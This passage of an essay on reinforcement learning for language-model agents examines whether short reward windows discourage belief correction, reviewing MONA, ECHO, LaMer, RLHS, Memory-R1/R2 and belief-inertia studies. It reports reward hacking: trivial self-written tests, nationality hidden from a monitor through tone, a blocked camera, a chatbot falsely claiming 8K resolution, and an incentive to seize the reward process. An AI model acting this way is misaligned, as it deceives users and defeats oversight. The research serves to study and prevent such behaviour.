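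Rentschler and Roberts attribute the result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. In true Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible payout for each machine from its beliefs, then plays the machine with the highest draw. Draws for a machine it knows little about vary widely, so the agent sometimes tries that machine. A network that estimates average rewards shouldn't do this. But a language model's estimates may vary erratically with the exact contents of its context, roughly as if they were random draws, and vary less once it has seen more evidence. They say this mechanism has no theoretical proof.

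Exploration also gives up little expected payout at the start of the slot-machine game, because a player that knows nothing about the three machines expects the same payout from each. Training at a discount of 0 so early in the game creates no incentive against varied choices, just as it creates none against clear function names. A correction with *c* = 0.1 is different, because the agent knows that submitting would earn more. The result is therefore good evidence that myopic training can leave useful behaviour in place, but it provides little evidence about behaviour that lowers the immediate score.

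A second experiment gives some idea of what happens when gathering information takes longer. The agent had to cross a small grid with holes in it, and earned more the sooner it reached the goal. Rewarding later episodes clearly helped, since the agent scored 0.67 with a cross-episode discount of 0.9 and 0.41 with a discount of 0, a difference well outside the margin of error. The 0.41 may include ordinary skill at moving around the grid, so it doesn't measure how much the agent still explored.

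In Krueger's game, the agents that kept cooperating without any selection between them also used Q-learning, whose estimates can be noisy or pick up the effects of earlier actions. Coding agents often learn by policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, so these two results may not carry over to them.

### The case for myopic training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue in *MONA* (2025) that developers should sometimes prevent an agent from learning through later rewards. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would reject. Some reward hacks need several steps that each look harmless. An overseer who can't recognise the plan can't penalise it, but can stop training from reinforcing the early steps with rewards from the later ones.

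Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its own reward plus the expected discounted reward that follows. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces everything that follows with an overseer's judgement:

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{j-i}r(s_j,a_j)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\quad r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

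Here *s* is the state, *a* the action and *r*<sup>I</sup> the immediate reward. The approval *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action led to. If the overseer predicted the future perfectly, the two expressions would be equal and the agent would learn the same behaviour from either. MONA is safer only to the extent that the overseer doesn't foresee, and so doesn't reward, the plans it would reject if it understood them.

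In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward for passing those tests. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on hidden tests. MONA trained the test-writing step only on the score for the tests. With MONA, the agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

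The second experiment involved loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent hid the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the agent's decisions, and its accuracy was about as high as it could be without knowing the nationality.

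The third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, where the camera detects it and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole. Each box earns a reward of 1 and every other step loses 0.01, so without discounting, blocking the camera increases the total reward unless it takes about 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

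These experiments show that counting later reward can make an agent's work worse when the agent can corrupt the later score. The test-writing agent and the shop's agent both do work whose value appears later, but the test-writing agent improved when the later score stopped counting, whereas the shop's agent would improve if the refunds counted. The experiments used small tasks built to contain a reward hack, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

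Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive to learn multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't use them. It also doesn't address one-step hacks, and it can keep an agent from finding good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues considered it unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it mainly for future systems whose plans people may be unable to judge.

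### Whether approval can pay for corrections

An overseer's approval could reward a correction before its benefits arrive. Suppose ten uses of the order totals will follow the submission, so the check has a later value of 10*g* = 0.47. If the overseer gives that much approval, the agent's reward for checking becomes 0.47 − 0.1 = +0.37. Any approval above 0.1 makes this reward positive, so the agent would still be rewarded for checking if the overseer underestimated the later value by three quarters.

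The overseer must recognise that a check is worthwhile, but it doesn't have to be able to find the bug. Carlsmith argues that people can often recognise good next steps they couldn't have thought of themselves. A failing test of order totals in a shop is an easy case, since any programmer can see why it might matter. But an agent that suspects an error for reasons the overseer doesn't understand would get little approval, and training would discourage the check as before.

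Rewarding every check would be a mistake. If a belief has less than about a 5% chance of being wrong, a careful check does more harm through false corrections than good through real ones, even before counting the time it takes. An agent rewarded 0.47 for each check would make these harmful checks too. It might also learn to make checks that look thorough but find nothing, which is a one-step reward hack that MONA can't prevent.

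Strictly myopic training passes no credit back from a successful repair to the checks that led to it, so a long investigation needs approval at every step. In the earlier flaky-test example, the overseer would have to approve each of about a dozen reruns before knowing its result. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that counts rewards over the next few steps and adds approval only after that. If it counted rewards over 20 turns, a developer could reward the whole investigation once and leave everything after it to the overseer's judgement.

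Letting the agent explain why a check matters would help the overseer, but it also gives the agent a way to influence the approval. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the same difficulty with an agent that plans a novel full of propaganda for AI. The overseer can't predict the novel's effects without reading the propaganda, but reading it may persuade the overseer.

Measuring the value of the repair directly can teach the agent to game the measurement. After the discount codes are finished, the developer could have a fixed copy of the agent build the refunds, then use the copy's score as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, with a fixed decision-maker. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because this led the decision-maker to the answers that scored well. In the shop, an agent might learn to leave notes that help the copy pass the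 tests without getting the totals right. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up to the grid experiment, calls the choice of approval an open problem. It explains that MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on actual outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What a longer window also rewards

A longer window rewards any plan that raises the score before the window closes, including plans nobody wants. If the shop's agent also earned reward for passing the refund tests, it could raise its reward by fixing the totals or by weakening the tests. Carlsmith describes the same problem on a larger scale, in which an agent that seeks reward within a month-long episode has an incentive to support any attempt to take control of the reward process that would succeed within that month.

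Longer episodes may also make an agent more likely to care about what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith's main reason is that such an agent gets more practice predicting and thinking about distant consequences, which could make long-term aims easier to learn. He also has an intuition that an agent trained to look a month ahead might come to value the indefinite future, but says he can't justify it. No experiment described here tests either idea on language models.

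An intermediate planning horizon may be enough in some cases. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in the camera experiment, the fully myopic agent did the task less reliably. With a somewhat longer horizon, the agent succeeded again without blocking the camera, but with too long a horizon, it began to block the camera. The researchers could find the safe range because they knew what the hack looked like, and a developer of a more capable agent might not know that.

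Developers can also keep episodes short and make correction a separate task. Carlsmith lists pointing out bugs in a codebase among the useful jobs that don't require long-term goals. An agent assigned only to check the shop's order totals earns its reward within that episode, since a reviewer can confirm a reported bug immediately. This doesn't help with errors that nobody thinks to look for. The agent that added the discount codes had already seen the failing test, but the checking agent would have to run it again, and might first read a note that calls it flaky.

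## Giving credit for corrections that pay off later

Lengthening episodes, as in TTI, or cutting them off at the right time, as in T3, can help an agent learn from the reward it gets. But neither adds the value of the later refunds to the reward for the session in which the agent could fix the rounding bug. Better credit assignment doesn't either, because it only divides up reward that is already counted in training.

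Zhang defines the credit for an action as the average difference in final reward between taking that action and taking some alternative from the same state. This credit depends on how far into the future rewards are counted. With no uses left before submission, the careful check in the shop has a credit of −0.1 if the horizon ends at submission and +0.37 if it includes ten later uses. An algorithm that estimated the −0.1 perfectly would train the agent to skip the check.

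### Rewarding each turn for what it reveals

Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, reward each turn for how much it narrows down the answer. In their main experiment, an agent has to identify a secret number by asking questions, such as whether the number is even, and a second model answers truthfully. If *C*<sub>t</sub> is the set of numbers still possible before turn *t*, the main part of the reward is the fraction that the answer rules out:

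$$r_t = \frac{|C_t| - |C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}$$

The method, also called ECHO, then compares this reward with what other attempts at the same puzzle earned at the same turn:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(i)} = \frac{r_t^{(i)} - \text{mean}_t}{\text{sd}_t + \epsilon}$$

Here *i* is one attempt, the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts still running at turn *t*, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With 100 possible numbers left, asking whether the number is even earns 0.5, and asking the same question again earns 0. GRPO would give both questions the same credit, based on how the whole attempt went.

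Nath and colleagues prove that no method based only on an attempt's total reward can fully correct this. If a turn was useful in one attempt and useless in another with the same total, the method has to give that turn the same credit in both.

The same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained with ECHO and with GRPO using the same reward function, so the results isolate the effect of credit assignment.

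| Training | Found the number | Questions that ruled nothing out | Found the number after such a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 38.6% | 6.4% |
| GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% | 9.3% |
| ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% | 31.8% |

ECHO succeeded about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger model that found the number 43.1% of the time without special training. In a second task, where an agent had to build a structure from other agents' descriptions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ECHO finished more structures than the Claude models.

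These tasks last only 10 or 20 turns. In the number game, the software can also list which numbers remain possible, but nobody can make such a list for most real tasks. The list reflects the evidence, so it doesn't show whether the agent believes something false. Every answer in the game is true, so a correction never has to put numbers back on the list. If an earlier answer could turn out to be unreliable, a correction might have to do so, and the formula would give it a negative reward.

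If a developer used ECHO in the shop, the list would contain possible reasons why the discount codes don't work yet. Finding the rounding bug would earn nothing because it rules out none of them. If the developer added possible causes of the failing order-total test, the investigation would earn a reward. But this changes what earns a reward, which no rule for sharing out the old reward could do.

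### Linking one episode to the next

A developer can make the reward reflect a correction's later value by counting what happens in later episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with LaMer, which groups up to three episodes into a trial. If the agent fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries the same task again from the same starting state, with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context. The trial ends when an attempt succeeds.

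The cross-episode return for an action at step *t* of episode *n* is

$$G_t^{(n)} = W_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{ep}}^{\,m-n}\, W_0^{(m)}$$

*W*<sub>t</sub> is the return from step *t* to the end of an episode, so *W*<sub>0</sub> is the return of a whole episode. *N* is the number of episodes in the trial, and γ<sub>ep</sub> is a discount factor applied once per episode. With the default γ<sub>ep</sub> of 0.6, an action in a failed first attempt gets credit of 0.6 if the second attempt succeeds and 0.36 if only the third does, ignoring any discount within an episode.

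The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with LaMer and with several single-episode methods. GiGPO, a relative of GRPO, was the best of the single-episode methods. The table gives the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
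| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, a developer would choose the GiGPO agent after testing one attempt, but the LaMer agent after allowing two or three. The LaMer agent solves fewer tasks at first but learns more from its failures. The formula predicts this kind of reversal between an agent that spends effort on learning and one that doesn't.

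The training seems to matter more than the chance to reflect. Without training, the same model solved 9.8% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts when prompted to reflect on its failures, about the same as with prompts that didn't ask for reflection. LaMer trains the reflection using the reward from the next episode, so an agent gets more reward for writing a note that helps its next attempt, whereas the agent in the shop loses no reward by writing "flaky".

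The LaMer agent also did best with only its short reflections in memory. It solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts that way, compared with 69.5% when it had only the full record of its earlier attempts and 74.4% when it had both.

Counting later episodes more heavily didn't always help. A discount factor of 0.6 gave the best results on Sokoban and WebShop, while MineSweeper did better with 0.9. In the shop, the right discount factor would depend on how the later uses were spread out. If all ten came in the next session, a factor of 0.6 would make the careful check worth 0.6 × 0.47 − 0.1, or about +0.18. If one came in each of the next ten sessions, the check would be worth −0.03 with a factor of 0.6 and +0.18 with a factor of 0.9.

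In the researchers' implementation, LaMer took about twice as long to train as the single-episode method, even though both used the same number of attempts. Single-episode attempts can run in parallel, but a LaMer episode can't start until the one before it ends. Linking a month of coding sessions would make this delay much worse.

A LaMer agent also retries one task from a clean start. Its mistakes carry over only through its context, so it never has to build on a faulty file it left behind. Because a successful attempt ends the trial, the agent that finishes the discount codes would have no later episode in which to get reward for the repair. To reward the repair, a developer would have to keep the repository between episodes, follow the discount codes with the refunds, and continue the trial after a success. The agents did improve on kinds of household tasks they hadn't trained on. For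 example, they succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for agents trained on single episodes. But these were short tasks in a familiar environment.

### When the agent can't yet use what it learns

An agent trained on the total reward from many episodes can still fail to learn to investigate. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) shows this in a game with several slot machines. The first machine always paid 0.5. The others averaged 0 as a group, but some paid much more than 0.5. Over 100 plays, the best plan is to try the other machines, find a good one and keep playing it.

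At the start of training, an agent hasn't learned to stick with a good machine after finding it. Trying other machines therefore lowers its total reward, so training makes it try them less often. It then rarely finds out which machines are good, gets little practice at using that information, and never learns that trying other machines can increase its total reward.

Norman and Clune trained RL² five times on this game. RL² uses one policy to maximise total reward over a sequence of episodes. In four of the runs, the agent learned to play only the first machine, which gave it exactly 50 points. When the first machine gave 0 points instead, RL² learned to explore and did well. The long window did not ensure that the agent explored when exploring meant giving up a reliable reward.

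Their own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The first explores, and gets credit when the second does better than before in the next episode. The second tries to earn as much as possible using what the first found. The developer combines them only after training, choosing how many episodes to explore before switching. First-Explore averaged 127.7 points in the slot-machine game, compared with 56.1 for RL². It also did better in a maze where most treasures were traps, averaging 0.47 points when the best possible average was at most 0.64. Two of the three other methods learned to spin on the spot, which avoided the traps and earned exactly 0.

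The same trap could occur in linked coding sessions. If the agent building refunds ignores the corrected notes most of the time, the correction does little good. If a check lowers the score by 0.1 and there are ten later uses with no discount, the later agent must act on the result at least 21% of the time to make up for that loss. Below that, training discourages checks, so the later agent has fewer corrections to learn from. LaMer also trains a single policy on summed reward, but the trap is probably easier to avoid there because it starts from a language model that can already make some use of information in its context.

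First-Explore credits the exploring policy only for results in the next episode, so training doesn't reward it for finding information that becomes useful three sessions later. Norman and Clune suggest basing the credit on a weighted sum over all later episodes instead. Training also doesn't penalize the policy for losses it incurs while exploring, and they warn that a robot cook trained this way might endanger people while trying a new recipe. Similarly, an agent investigating the shop's live payment system could do more damage than the rounding bug if it ignored the losses it caused.

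### Estimating what comes after the cut-off

A developer can keep episodes short and add an estimate of what would have followed. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. It calculates the value *v* of a state *s* from the rewards before the time limit *T* and the estimated value of the last state reached:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v(S_T) \mid S_t = s\right]$$

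In one example, an agent on a small grid could earn 50 points in one corner or 20 in another, and each episode lasted three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a real ending learned to head for the nearer corner. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the 50 points from everywhere on the grid, even from squares too far away to get there in one episode.

The one-legged robot that had learned to throw itself forward at the finish also did better with bootstrapping. After training in episodes of a few hundred steps, it could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes were usually long enough for only one target, but the agent trained with bootstrapping learned to reach many more in a row than an agent trained without it.

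In the shop, the estimate would have to include the expected future benefit of having the right order totals. An accurate estimate would raise the reward for the careful check to +0.37, as an overseer's approval could.

The agent can learn such an estimate only by experiencing what follows. The hopping robot gets this experience easily, because its position at step 300 looks much like its position at step 50, and it has seen what follows step 50 many times. If every coding episode ends at submission, the agent never sees what happens to a shop with faulty totals. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states so that agents see more of the situations that matter. A developer could start some episodes from repositories that earlier agents left behind, including some with hidden errors. Later tasks in those repositories would then show which errors cause serious problems.

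The training method also has to use such estimates. PPO does, but GRPO doesn't, so a developer using GRPO would need to add a separate estimator. The software also has to treat submission as a truncation rather than a termination.

### Judging with hindsight

People who judge an agent's work may also have to guess its later effects. Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer. If people judge a conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot can raise its score by making them too optimistic about the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing the judge a simulated outcome first would prevent this.

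The main setting was an online marketplace. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask. Buying nothing gave the customer a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product gave −1. A suitable product gave 1 if it was the cheapest that met the requirement, and less if the customer paid more than necessary.

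One language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged the conversations. In ordinary training, it chose between two conversations immediately after the customer's decision. In hindsight training, it was first given the outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. In ordinary training, simulated satisfaction rose while the customer's real utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In hindsight training, satisfaction and utility both rose.

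Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction with the service from 1 to 5, once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgement | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
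| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings taken before the outcome hardly distinguish the two chatbots, so it took a longer scored window to show which one served people better. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten answers, but the differences are large. It also concerned a customer's mistaken beliefs, whereas the agent in the shop is itself mistaken. The incentive is similar because the harm from either belief appears only after behaviour is usually scored.

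In the shop, a judge could compare two versions of the discount-code session, each followed by a simulated refund session. This would be harder to protect from manipulation than the marketplace was. In the marketplace, the simulator could determine whether a television had 8K resolution without reading the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot had nothing to gain by distorting them. A simulated refund session has to use the agent's code and notes, so the agent could game it just as it could game a refund score from a fixed copy. MONA's approval avoids this risk only if the overseer can foresee the refunds without a simulation.

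A simulation can also leave out the chain of events that makes an error harmful. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for processes with many stages. A simulated refund session would reveal faulty totals only if it included orders whose prices exposed the rounding error.

### Rewarding memory updates for later answers

An agent's memory is a natural place to reward corrections, because the answer to a later question can show whether a stored belief was right. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to manage notes on long conversations. For each new piece of information, the model can add, update or delete a note, or do nothing. A second model, which stays fixed during this part of training, then uses the notes to answer a question. The first model gets a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and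 0 otherwise.

In one of their examples, a man says he has adopted a dog named Buddy and later says he has adopted another named Scout. An untrained memory manager took the second statement as a contradiction and deleted Buddy, which is a false correction. The trained one updated the note to include both dogs, so the model answering questions could correctly say that he had two. A reward for the number of notes changed would have favoured neither action, but a reward for answering the later question correctly penalises the deletion.

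The main test used questions about conversations averaging about 600 turns. The table gives scores out of 100 from a language-model judge. Mem0 is an earlier memory system without this training, and the imitation version learned from examples written by GPT-5.

| Base model | Mem0 | Imitation | Memory-R1 with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.7 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 61.1 | 61.5 |

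Most of the improvement over Mem0 came from imitation alone, and reinforcement learning added only 0.4 points for Qwen. The results also combine a trained memory manager with a trained answering model, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better corrections. Still, the method needed only 152 training questions, which suggests later answers are a usable source of reward.

Credit becomes harder to assign when notes build up over many sessions. If an agent writes different notes in the first session of two attempts, it starts the second session with different memories in each, but GRPO compares the results as though the starting points were equal. A good update can then get a poor score because of an error in earlier notes, or because a later update overwrote the good one.

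Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, address this with two kinds of comparison. The first uses questions about each session to test the memory left at the end of a whole conversation, so a note has to remain useful until then. The second restores the memory from just before a chosen session and runs that session several times. Since these attempts start from identical memories, differences in their scores aren't due to earlier errors. The researchers lengthen the training conversations from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32, because early mistakes in a long conversation affect everything that follows. They report large gains over earlier memory agents after training on only two conversations.

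Memory-R2 may still credit the wrong session for some corrections, because it assigns the score for each question to the session that contained the evidence. Suppose the agent writes down a fact wrongly in session 3, then repairs the note in session 12 without any new evidence. Questions about that fact improve the score for session 3, and session 12 gets no credit for the repair. If the correcting evidence appears in session 12, a question based on it can credit the right session. The comparison from a restored memory doesn't solve the problem, because it tests the agent only on the evidence in the repeated session, immediately after that session.

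Research on this problem has grown quickly. *Memory Type Varies*, an October 2026 paper, surveys related work in which agents learn what to store and when to forget. *MemPO* (2026) gives memory its own share of the credit within a single task. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains a model to score each memory action. *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) argues that one final reward can't show which of several cooperating agents should improve, but warns that rewards based on handcrafted criteria can lead to reward hacking. Agents could exploit a criterion such as "corrected an outdated note" in this way.

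### Paying for corrections as such

If an agent earns a bonus for every correction, it can gain by making mistakes first. For example, in a two-step task, the agent writes a claim in its notes and then may correct it. It earns 1 if the final note is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a correction takes 0.1 off the score. The developer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each correction.

| Behaviour | Original reward | With a bonus per correction | With potential-based shaping |
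|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the truth immediately | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes a falsehood, then corrects it | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Writes a falsehood and leaves it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus for corrections, an agent that knows the truth earns the most reward by writing a falsehood and then correcting it. If an agent always corrects its errors and is right the first time with probability *s*, its average reward is 1.2 − 0.2*s*, so training favours lower accuracy at the first step even if the agent doesn't plan this.

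Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The developer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let Φ be 0.3 while the note is right and 0 otherwise, including before the agent writes anything and after the task closes. With γ = 1, an agent that writes the truth gets 0.3 for writing it and loses 0.3 at the close. An agent that writes a falsehood gets nothing at first, then 0.3 for the correction, and also loses 0.3 at the close. The added rewards come to zero in both cases. In general, all the potentials in the middle of an episode cancel:

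$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is zero, the total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so it can't change which behaviour is best. It can still help the agent learn faster, because the agent is rewarded for a correction immediately instead of at the end.

ECHO's main reward doesn't cancel in this way. Narrowing 100 numbers down to one by repeated halving earns a total of about 3.4, but ruling them out one at a time earns about 4.2. Agents had little reason to adopt the slower method, because a 10-turn game is too short for it and ECHO compares attempts turn by turn. Without discounting, a reward based on the drop in the logarithm of the number of candidates would remove the difference in totals, since every route from 100 candidates to one would earn the same amount.

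Language models have also learned to correct themselves with a bonus. SCoRe, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has a model answer a maths or coding problem twice. Ordinary training on both answers tends to produce a model that gives its best answer first and then changes little. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then trains both, with an extra reward for the second answer of

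$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the scores of the two answers and α is a positive number. Changing a wrong answer to a right one earns α, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses α, so the bonus discourages false corrections.

This formula alone doesn't rule out deliberate errors. If the first answer's return included all later rewards, two right answers would earn 2 in total, while a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 1 + α, which is more when α is above 1. Training only the second answer on the bonus would remove this incentive. Potential-based shaping would also remove it, because it would give α for a right first answer as well. Both answers in SCoRe concern the same problem and count towards the same score, so the method teaches correction within an episode but doesn't reward benefits that come after the episode ends.

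Standard potential-based shaping doesn't reward later benefits either. In the shop, the careful check would still score −0.1 when no uses remained, because the agent would have to give back any bonus at the close. A developer can change this by letting the agent keep the final potential. If Φ at the close equals the estimated later value of the state, the agent receives 0.47 for the check and scores +0.37, the same as with bootstrapping. An agent that broke the totals and then repaired them would gain nothing from the extra mistake, because it would end in the same state as one that had left working totals alone. To give this reward, somebody has to find out whether the totals are right when the agent submits, for example by including the order-total test in the score.

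## Whether short episodes explain the beliefs agents fail to correct

Rewarding corrections for their later value will help only if agents fail to make them because that reward is missing. But agents often keep a mistaken belief even when correcting it would raise their score in the same episode. A short scored window can't directly explain those failures, so a developer who fixed only the window might still have agents that overlook their mistakes.

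### Studies of uncorrected beliefs

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of language-model agents on tasks from eight scientific fields. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks followed a set procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to work out something hidden, such as which ions a solution contained. For a sample of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step by its role in the reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief. On 25 runs that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time.

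In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. Agents revised a belief in response to a refutation in 26% of runs and never updated a belief in 71%. Not all of these are errors, since an agent whose first belief was right may have nothing to revise. Agents ignored evidence most often on tasks with a set procedure (82% of runs), where they also succeeded most often. But they also ignored it in 60% of runs on tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, and even the best agents did poorly on the hardest of these tasks.

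*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an agent ignores new evidence. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, an agent may see a knife on a countertop and then write that it still needs to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases from two kinds of agent, one trained on example runs and the other by reinforcement learning. At three points, they then asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact and compared its scores for "yes" and "no".

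Before the agent acted, its answers leaned only slightly either way. After it acted but before it saw the result, it leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. Seeing the result moved it only a little, and on average it still leaned the wrong way. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a description of the true situation to the context, the agents answered correctly and completed many more of the tasks, so the agents could often use the right belief once they had it. The researchers selected these cases because the agent had ignored evidence, so the probing results don't show how common the problem is.

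Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured how a model's belief updates change over a long game. In the simplest version, an opponent repeatedly chooses A or B and belongs to one of two types, *z* or *z*′. The researchers trained a linear classifier to estimate the model's belief about the type from its internal activity. If *O*<sub>t</sub> is the odds that the model gives to *z* over *z*′ after round *t*, and π is the probability that a given type takes the observed action *a*, a correct update satisfies

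$$O_t = O_{t-1}\times\frac{\pi_z(a)}{\pi_{z'}(a)}$$

In one example, one type of opponent chooses A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each time the opponent chooses A, the odds in favour of the second type should be multiplied by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. This factor is the same in round 10 as in round 1, so updates should not shrink as confidence grows. The researchers measured updates on a logarithmic scale, so an update half the correct size would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

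Llama 3.1 70B made updates of about the right size in early rounds but made them too small later. The correlation between actual and correct updates fell below half its starting value by round 10. In two harder games, a form of poker and a game of hidden identities, it fell that far by the third turn. Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B also made smaller updates as games went on. The models were prompted to answer immediately, so models that reason first may do better.

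The evidence that agents settle on an interpretation too early is weaker. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions ten times each, using a search tool. The more similar the model's internal states were across runs of a question at the fourth step, the less those runs varied in length (a correlation of −0.35). Most of this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for how similar the retrieved text was. Internal states were also about as similar on questions that the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right. Because the measure compares separate runs, it can't show whether an agent kept its belief after seeing contrary evidence.

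### A false belief that lasted for weeks

Agents can also keep false beliefs when they have plenty of time to correct them. The AI Village is a public experiment in which language-model agents, each with its own computer and lasting notes, work on goals set by the organisers. One of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), spent weeks believing that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), it reported such attacks 58 times in a week when it was supposed to be playing a text-based game. A language model wrote that summary, so details may be wrong.

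On 22 June 2026, the organisers asked the other agents to help Gemini. It had just searched successfully for a tool to change its firewall, and took this as evidence that the adversary was blocking only certain keywords. The other agents persuaded it to run two ordinary tests: fetching a web page from the command line and simulating a software installation. Both worked, and Gemini retracted its claim. AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, a blog post by the organisers, puts the recovery at nine minutes. AI Digest's summary gives about three hours, but that includes installing and using the software that Gemini had thought the adversary was blocking.

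The correction was still in Gemini's notes a week later, but Gemini was no better at its tasks. It had given up one false explanation for its failures but now blamed software bugs, although most of the failures came from clicking in the wrong place. A person had traced similar trouble to its misclicks almost a year earlier, according to AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*.

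A few minutes of testing would have saved weeks of work, and Gemini would have benefited the same day. It also earned no reward for finishing early, because it wasn't in training. This is one unusual case, so we can't tell much from it about how often such beliefs last, but it shows that giving an agent more time may not be enough to correct them.

### What each explanation predicts

| Possible cause | When failures should be common | What should help |
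|---|---|---|
| Short scored window | When the benefit comes after scoring, especially after training with a short window | Scoring later results |
| Time costs | When a check delays reward or uses scarce turns | Removing the cost |
| Limits of the model | Even when correction is free and pays immediately, and before reinforcement learning | Training the model to update its beliefs |
| Long or error-filled context | When the history is long or contains many mistakes | Shortening or correcting the history |
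| Missing evidence | Until contrary evidence reaches the agent | Supplying the evidence |

Several of these causes may act together. For example, an agent that learned under time pressure may not look for contrary evidence, and may then carry the false belief into later sessions through its notes.

### When the benefit falls inside the window

In the knife example, the agent has already received the evidence, and it needs the knife before the episode ends. In the formula, *c* is close to zero and at least one use remains, so correcting the belief should raise the score. The models playing Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games also receive a payoff every round and don't have to give up a turn to update their beliefs. They can't tell from their prompts when the game will end, so they have no reason to treat evidence as less useful in round 10.

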